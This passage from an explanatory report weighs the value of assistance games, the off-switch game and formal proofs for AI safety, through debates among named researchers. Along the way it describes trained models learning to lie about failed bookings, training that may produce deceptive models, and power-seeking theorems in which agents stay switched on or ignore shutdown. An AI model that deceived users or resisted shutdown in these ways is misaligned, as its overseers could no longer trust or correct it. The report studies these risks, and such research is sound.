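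With unlimited computing power, the number of messages in Nayebi's method also grows in proportion to the number of states a task can be in. A task that depends on 30 yes-or-no facts already has more than a billion states. When computing power is limited and messages are noisy, the time can grow exponentially with the number of states. In the most demanding version, the players may need more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. These figures describe how long Nayebi's own procedures can take, and someone may find faster ones, though no procedure can beat the lower bound.

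Nayebi argues that we should avoid anything that is inefficient even for ideal players, because real ones will do worse. An impossibility result therefore seems easier to apply than a guarantee, since it doesn't require real people to perform as well as the model assumes. But if the result is a worst-case bound, real tasks may be much easier than that worst case. Laidlaw and colleagues' building assistant, for example, coped with a vast number of possible goals because real houses are so regular.

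Nayebi advises looking for this kind of structure. He recommends giving AI systems narrower tasks and training them on human preferences first, so that they start closer to people's views. His own design for a corrigible assistant needs agreement on only five rewards. He adds that a disagreement about how to make a sandwich is less serious than one about how to run a nuclear power plant, so people can focus on the tasks where agreement matters.

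### When proofs become cheap

Proofs about real software used to be rare because they took so much work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, with proofs that a computer can check. Claude had to fix bugs in some of the libraries first. Anthropic describes the project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*.

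This was possible because code can have an exact specification. "The program never uses memory that doesn't belong to it" has a precise meaning, and a computer can check a proof of it. Even these proofs have conditions. For example, one proof covers only single-threaded test programs built from a library for a certain type of chip, and only inputs up to a fixed size. But engineers can read those conditions and decide whether their own program meets them. Nobody can yet write an equally exact version of "the assistant never manipulates its user", so the hard part of that requirement is choosing the right assumptions, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't help much with that.

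Making proofs easier to produce does help with the parts of an AI system that are ordinary code. Carey wanted the off switch to depend on a small module that engineers can verify, and such verification is now much easier. In Bajcsy and Fisac's filter, engineers could verify the code that replaces a blocked action, but not the neural network's decisions about what to block. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could provide machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims, which tend to be fragile, and save prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

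Proof checkers can also catch mistakes in the theory. The main theorem in an earlier version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper was wrong because of how the paper defined stability. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the error, and the acknowledgements thank the proof checker Lean for not accepting Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof. A checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from a definition of stability, but it can't determine whether arguments about medicine or economic policy are stable in that sense.

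AI systems might also vary the assumptions of a model like the off-switch game and show in days, instead of years, which ones a result depends on. The same ability would make it easy to find assumptions under which almost any product is "provably safe", so customers and regulators would have to read the assumptions as carefully as the conclusion.

Proofs can't replace measurements of how people behave. For a safety filter, a developer could record how often users do something to which the assistant had assigned zero probability. If this happened in one conversation in 10,000 and the assistant had a million conversations a day, the theorem wouldn't cover 100 of them.

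## Why do researchers disagree about the value of these models?

Researchers can accept every theorem described so far and still disagree about whether proving them was worth the effort. Stuart Russell presents assistance games as the foundation of a new way to build AI. In *Human Compatible* he argues that the field should stop giving machines fixed objectives, which at the time would have meant changing how almost everyone worked. He acknowledges that the foundation is unfinished, partly because most of what people do is a small step in some larger plan, and most alternatives never occur to them. Rohin Shah gave an example in his newsletter summary of the book. He hadn't compared writing the summary with becoming a fireman, so an assistant would be wrong to infer his career preferences from it.

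Shah calls assistance games "math poetry about what we want". He compares them to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Both describe a good goal, but neither explains how to build a machine that achieves it, because that depends on where the machine's abilities come from. In a later forum discussion, Shah separated the problem of what an AI system should do, which assistance games address, from the problem of how to make it do that. He considers the second problem more pressing and spends most of his time on it.

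Others think this research has little to do with modern AI. In the same discussion, Daniel Filan asked the AI safety researcher Alex Turner whether assistance games were mostly irrelevant to deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Turner said yes, "with moderate confidence". Filan disagreed, and Shah pointed out that he and his colleagues had used deep learning to solve assistance games.

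Shah also gives the theory some credit as a forecast, because chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude behave as it recommends, more like assistants than like machines with goals of their own. But he doubts that CIRL research did much to cause this. The credit should be modest in any case, since a company selling a product to the public has an obvious reason to make it helpful. Chatbots also resemble the theory's assistant more in role than in reasoning. In the REVOIR experiments, ordinary language-model agents often guessed what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking.

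### The rocket equation

In a 2022 discussion on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, Richard Ngo, who had designed a course on AI safety, wrote that assistance games were nowhere near as promising as Russell makes them out to be. Shah thought the two disagreed because Ngo expected neural networks to lead to human-level AI and Russell expected something else to. Another commenter objected to the theory itself, arguing that 99% of the problem in CIRL is in the rule for updating beliefs about what people value, and that the rest of the theory just moves the problem into a small part of the model that everyone then ignores.

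*How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* had already raised this objection, arguing that the choice of prior matters little and that the update rule contains almost the entire problem. For example, two assistants with the same prior would draw opposite conclusions from Mia's workday tea if one assumed she was rational and the other that she was anti-rational. Shah had replied that a CIRL game has, by construction, a true reward function for the assistant to find. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* answers that the designers still have to work out what human preferences are, and can't leave the key assumptions to machine learning.

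In the 2022 exchange, Shah accepted that 99% of the problem might remain. He asked his critic to imagine trying to get to the Moon and discovering the rocket equation:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel ÷ mass without fuel)

Suppose the trip requires a total gain in speed of 12 km/s and the exhaust leaves the engine at 4 km/s. The logarithm must then be 3, so the rocket has to weigh about 20 times as much with fuel as without. Fuel therefore makes up about 95% of the launch weight, which is difficult but not absurd. Shah argued that anyone who found this equation should be excited, even though almost all the work of building a rocket would still lie ahead.

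Ngo replied that the rocket equation accounts for significantly more than 5% of the conceptual work of reaching the Moon, while CIRL accounts for less than 5%, and probably less than 1%, of the conceptual work of alignment. Shah didn't know how Ngo was separating conceptual work from other work. He thought there was about a 50% chance that the objection about updating would doom the whole approach, and said that if there were no other objections, pursuing it would be the obvious choice.

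He also asked whether any rival idea solved more than 1% of the problem. Oliver Habryka suggested six, including inner optimisation (the possibility that training produces a program with goals of its own) and instrumental convergence (the idea that very different goals tend to require the same means, such as staying switched on). Shah ranked assistance games above all of them except inner optimisation.

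The percentages don't settle the disagreement, because nobody could measure them. The comparison with rockets is more useful, and I think it supports the critics.

 

With the rocket equation, an engineer can measure the exhaust speed on a test stand, weigh the rocket and calculate whether the trip is possible. The corresponding input in an assistance game is the human model, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't determine it. The off-switch game comes closest to the rocket equation, because a travel company could measure how often its assistant and its customers are wrong about bookings. Shah is right that a theory can be valuable while leaving most of the work undone, but the rocket equation reduced much of that work to measuring quantities, and assistance games mostly haven't done this.

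An older defence of theory, a dialogue published by MIRI, also used rockets. One character asks how the mathematics will improve actual rocket designs. Another replies that the question assumes much too direct a link, because everyone is still confused about how rockets move and the mathematicians are trying to become less confused. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* agrees that Newtonian mechanics would help, but points out that reaching the Moon also meant solving many other problems.

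### Training finds the program

Shah has a different reason for not working on assistance games. In a June 2022 discussion, *Is CIRL a promising agenda*, he called them "a pretty great framework" and said he would be excited about them if human-level AI looked likely to come from explicit planning or search, but he expected it to come from deep learning.

In a planning program, a programmer writes the part that stores beliefs about what the human wants and the part that chooses the best action given those beliefs. In deep learning, the programmer writes a training procedure that searches a vast space of possible programs for one that scores well, and the program it finds is the intelligent part of the system. For a safety result about assistance games to apply, this learned program has to maintain uncertainty about what the human wants and reduce it by observing the human. Developers can't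 require this, because they can only shape what the program does on the training inputs, and many different programs do the same thing on those inputs.

Suppose a developer trains an assistant on 10,000 requests to delete files and rewards it for asking before it deletes anything important. Training could produce a program that estimates whether the user might still want the files and asks if so, or one that asks whenever the request contains the word "delete". If every training request contains that word and involves important files, the two programs get the same score. But if a user later writes "make some room on this disk", only the first program asks before deleting the user's holiday photos.

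Evan Hubinger, one of 17 AI safety experts whom McLean (2024) interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, described a similar difficulty with deception. Developers can adjust the training procedure in ways that may greatly change the chance of producing a deceptive model, but they don't know whether an adjustment raises or lowers it. He thinks they need to be able to look inside the trained network to find out.

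This is a strong objection to the idea that choosing the right game is enough, but it applies to other targets too. A developer who wants an honest model, or one that follows Nayebi's ordered list of rewards, also has to hope that training finds a program that behaves well for reasons that carry over to new situations. Shah says anyone who tries to solve this problem for assistance games ends up reinventing much of what other alignment researchers already work on.

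Designers can make some of the reasoning visible, as with REVOIR's list of possible intents or AssistanceZero's guess about the blueprint, but the benefit is limited. AssistanceZero did just as well with its search turned off, so a readable guess about the blueprint doesn't prove that the network acts on it. REVOIR makes it no easier to see how the language model arrives at its ratings.

### How wrong can the human model be?

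Even with explicit planning, assistance games may have narrow safety margins. A slightly wrong human model could lead to a slightly wrong reward function, and a very powerful assistant that maximised it might still cause a catastrophe. Shah takes this objection seriously but isn't sure it is true. If it were the only one, he would still want a large part of the field to work on assistance games while others looked for approaches with wider margins.

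A commenter replied that the danger is greatest when the assistant learns only from people's actions. Such an assistant would have to infer how people rank possible futures for humanity from how their actions make those futures more or less likely, and Boltzmann rationality is a poor model of such actions.

Suppose that writing to a politician would raise the chance of a good future for humanity by one in a million, and that it takes effort worth 1 unit of reward. The assistant considers two kinds of person, one who values that future at 10 million units and one who doesn't value it at all. With β = 1, the person who cares would write the letter 99.99% of the time, because the letter is worth 10 units to them and takes effort worth 1. The person who doesn't care would not write it 73% of the time. If the assistant initially thinks both kinds are equally likely and then sees the human watch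 television instead of writing, it becomes 99.98% sure that the human doesn't care about humanity's future. The human more likely never thought of writing a letter, which makes this another example of Russell's problem.

Shah answers that any realistic assistant would also learn from what people say, and people can say that they don't want a terrible future. This helps, but it doesn't remove the error. In the example, each evening of television multiplies the odds that the person is indifferent rather than caring by about 5,900. Two evenings multiply them by about 35 million if the assistant treats each evening as an independent choice. Unless the assistant gives enormous weight to what the person says, the mistaken evidence soon outweighs it. The designers have to fix how the assistant interprets actions, for example by letting it consider that people overlook most of their options.

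Shah also suggests using the AI system's own abilities to build a better human model while people can still switch the system off. That seems sensible, but the off switch has to work before the human model is any good. The problem of fully updated deference is one reason not to rely on the system's uncertainty to keep the switch working.

### Theorems about perfect players

Many of the theorems in this report describe optimal players, but trained systems aren't optimal. Alex Turner learned how much this difference can matter from his own work on power-seeking. As *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* summarises the earlier result, when an agent can see everything, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps options open and stays alive. For example, suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If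 each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, staying on is best in 90% of cases.

Ngo told Turner that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. The optimal policy for a human trying to have many descendants would include being born with a vast store of useful knowledge, which doesn't help predict what actual humans do. Ngo also knew almost nothing about perfect play in the video game StarCraft, but could still predict that AlphaStar, a program that plays it, wouldn't take over the world. Turner defended his theorems as a simplification, like a physicist's spherical cow, to which researchers could add realistic details later. Ngo replied that an optimal policy in a world as complex as ours would require infinite computing power, which makes it a different kind of thing from a skilled agent rather than a simplified version of one.

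Turner later wrote that Ngo had been right, and that his own work had much less impact because he hadn't listened. He still thinks the theorems offer some interesting insight into systems that plan towards goals they represent internally.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* drops the assumption of optimality and considers decision-makers that someone can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a setting, such as their goal. If more outcomes require staying on than shutting down, more settings lead to staying on. This covers many more kinds of agent, but it is still about the number of settings, and developers don't choose settings at random. One forum commenter imagined an agent that can stop at any of a million steps and is rewarded for stopping at exactly one of them. More than 99.9% of possible reward functions favour continuing past step 436, yet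 a developer who wants the agent to stop there can train it to do so. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to the leading theorems of this kind.

The same caution applies to the off-switch game, whose theorem is a poor predictor of what a given trained model will do. A model may wait for permission because developers rewarded waiting, or ignore a shutdown because it has a habit of finishing jobs, and neither reason has much to do with the value of information.

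Optimal policies are still relevant to systems that never reach them, because training tends to push a system towards whatever scores higher. The models trained by Williams and colleagues weren't close to optimal at anything, but they learned to lie about failed bookings. Lying only had to come up during training and score better than honesty. Developers can therefore use a formal model that shows which behaviour scores highest to anticipate the direction of that push, but not how far it will go.

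### What a theory can provide

Defenders of theory say critics often look for the wrong kind of benefit. In *How theory can help AI safety*, Dovetail, a research group that studies the mathematics of agents, admits that it is very hard to see how a paper on category theory would change the code that programmers at OpenAI write. But the group distinguishes four levels at which a theory can help. The table gives one of Dovetail's examples for each level, along with the closest result from earlier sections.

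| What the theory provides | Dovetail's example | Closest result about people and AI |
|---|---|---|
| A direct calculation | Newton calculated tides and the paths of projectiles | REVOIR estimates whether a question is worth asking |
| Proof that something is possible | E = mc² showed that matter contains enormous energy | An uncertain assistant can have a reason to let people switch it off |
| Proof that something is impractical | Chaos theory rules out forecasting the weather a month ahead | Behaviour alone can't reveal a person's reward function |
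| A qualitative prediction | Programmers avoid an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of the input | Pursuing an incomplete objective can help at first and later do harm |

Einstein's equation implies that a gram of matter contains as much energy as a one-gigawatt power station produces in 25 hours. Nobody could build anything with this fact alone, but it gave physicists a reason to study radioactivity, and the mechanism became clear once they understood the atomic nucleus. Chaos theory gave forecasters a reason to stop trying to predict the weather in detail a month ahead. If errors in a forecast doubled every two days, an initial error of a thousandth of a degree would grow to 33 degrees within a month.

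Dovetail mostly hopes its work will provide qualitative predictions, for example that the probability of some outcome shrinks exponentially. It doesn't expect the work to provide direct calculations, but qualitative predictions can be useful without exact numbers. A fair coin has about a one in a million chance of landing heads 20 times in a row, and few decisions depend on whether the chance is really one in two million.

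Dovetail's historical examples are all successes, and they worked because people could check the theory's assumptions against the world. Chaos theory rules out monthly weather forecasts only when combined with measurements showing that the weather is chaotic. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is the easiest of those about people and AI to apply outside mathematics, because it holds for any pattern of behaviour, including real people's. The off-switch theorem is much harder to apply because it depends on what the assistant believes and how often the human errs.

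Dovetail also hopes that a mathematical description of a corrigible system would give engineers a strong reason to build one. The learned-program objection applies here too, since engineers can't yet build a neural network's reasoning to a specification. A theorem about training would be a better answer. Dovetail mentions that a training method with a provable chance of producing a corrigible agent might be found, but nobody has found one.

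### Why more theory, or less?

Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher, argues for more theory in an interview with Petillo. Making a harmless AI is easy, since a program that does nothing is harmless, but it is hard to make a safe one that is powerful enough to defend people against dangerous AI built by others. Such a system would have to plan better than any human in situations far from anything in its training data, and no existing theory can predict whether its good behaviour would carry over. She argues that trial and error is a poor substitute for theory because it can produce capable systems long before anyone knows how to align them, much as evolution produced the human brain without any understanding.

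Kosoy wants a theory general enough to include humans, partly so that it can define what it means for an AI to learn values from a person. She acknowledges that researchers still have no good mathematical explanation of why large deep learning networks work. They have results only for networks with two or three layers, or under other simplifying assumptions.

Kosoy is right about the gap, and more testing can't fully close it because tests also cover only some situations. It is less clear whether theorists can close it in time. In the interview, she expected dangerous AI to be several decades away, whereas MIRI, which has funded her work, had turned to policy because it didn't expect to have enough time to develop the theory. AI systems that write proofs could speed up the theoretical work, but someone still has to decide what is worth proving.

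Dmitry Vaintrob argues both sides in *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?* He thinks a real understanding of AI will require more theory, and he has seen people dismiss even modest improvements to known techniques as too theoretical. He has also seen projects he considers word salad get funded because nobody at the funder could recognize the problem. He says good theorists tend to fall into "elegance traps", where they get some promising early results and then keep making one big programme deeper and more general long after it has stopped producing new ideas or applications. A warning sign is an application that only the programme's own members think belongs to it.

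Work on assistance games shows some signs of this. Researchers have spent a decade changing the assumptions of the off-switch game, and it is hard to name a developer who did anything differently as a result. REVOIR is a real application, but Dong and colleagues reached almost the same rule for asking questions without an assistance game. Still, the variations exposed errors in how people had interpreted the original theorem, and AssistanceZero solved a problem that had blocked the field for years. Vaintrob himself warns that credit is hard to assign in science, asking which parts of a mobile phone would exist without the theory of relativity.

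Many of the experts whom McLean interviewed between March 2023 and February 2024 worried about too much theory. Nine of the 17 criticised the field's reliance on abstract arguments, mainly those of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and four criticised research that was too theoretical. Turner complained of long chains of reasoning that nobody looked for ways to test. Adrià Garriga-Alonso doubted that several current theory programmes would help, including infra-Bayesianism, which is part of Kosoy's work. Adam Gleave largely agreed with the critics but warned against going too far the other way. (He had co-written one of the papers showing how fragile the off-switch result is, so he was not against using such models.)

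The interviews show that scepticism about theory was common within AI safety itself. These numbers don't measure opinion of assistance games specifically, because those weren't the main target. McLean also didn't choose a representative sample, and nobody from MIRI was available to take part.

### What the disagreement depends on

Part of the dispute is about how people will build advanced AI. Shah's enthusiasm depends on this, but Ngo says his own objection doesn't, so they would still disagree even if they held the same view of deep learning's future. Today's leading systems are large trained networks, the kind Shah expected assistance games to help least. In an interview with Wiblin, he said that Google's Gemini is a single set of model weights that has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints, and that a change meant to improve safety can upset others that nobody had thought about. This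 makes it hard to persuade companies to adopt the complete redesign that Russell wants. They could more easily adopt a component that sits outside the model, such as a program that decides when to ask the user a question.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as progress. Those who think the difficult part is working out what a safe assistant should do can count the off-switch game as progress, because it showed why uncertainty about the goal matters, and its failures showed where uncertainty isn't enough. But this kind of work achieved very little if the difficult part is getting a trained network to behave that way. The value of theoretical work may also change over time. Hubinger defends MIRI's older theoretical work, arguing that there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on at the time. By the time McLean interviewed him, he thought the best work was all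 empirical. A researcher can therefore believe that the CIRL paper was a good use of time in 2016 and that a similar paper would be a poor one now.

The remaining disagreement is about how much error people can tolerate. If most mistakes are as easy to undo as the building assistant's extra row of blocks, a roughly correct human model is good enough, and people can improve it as they go. But if a single mistake by a very powerful system could be permanent, the model has to be right about the things that matter most before anyone switches the system on. Better measurements of how quickly small errors in a human model turn into large losses would help settle this. Laidlaw and colleagues made a start by testing each assistant with several human models, but only in a building game.
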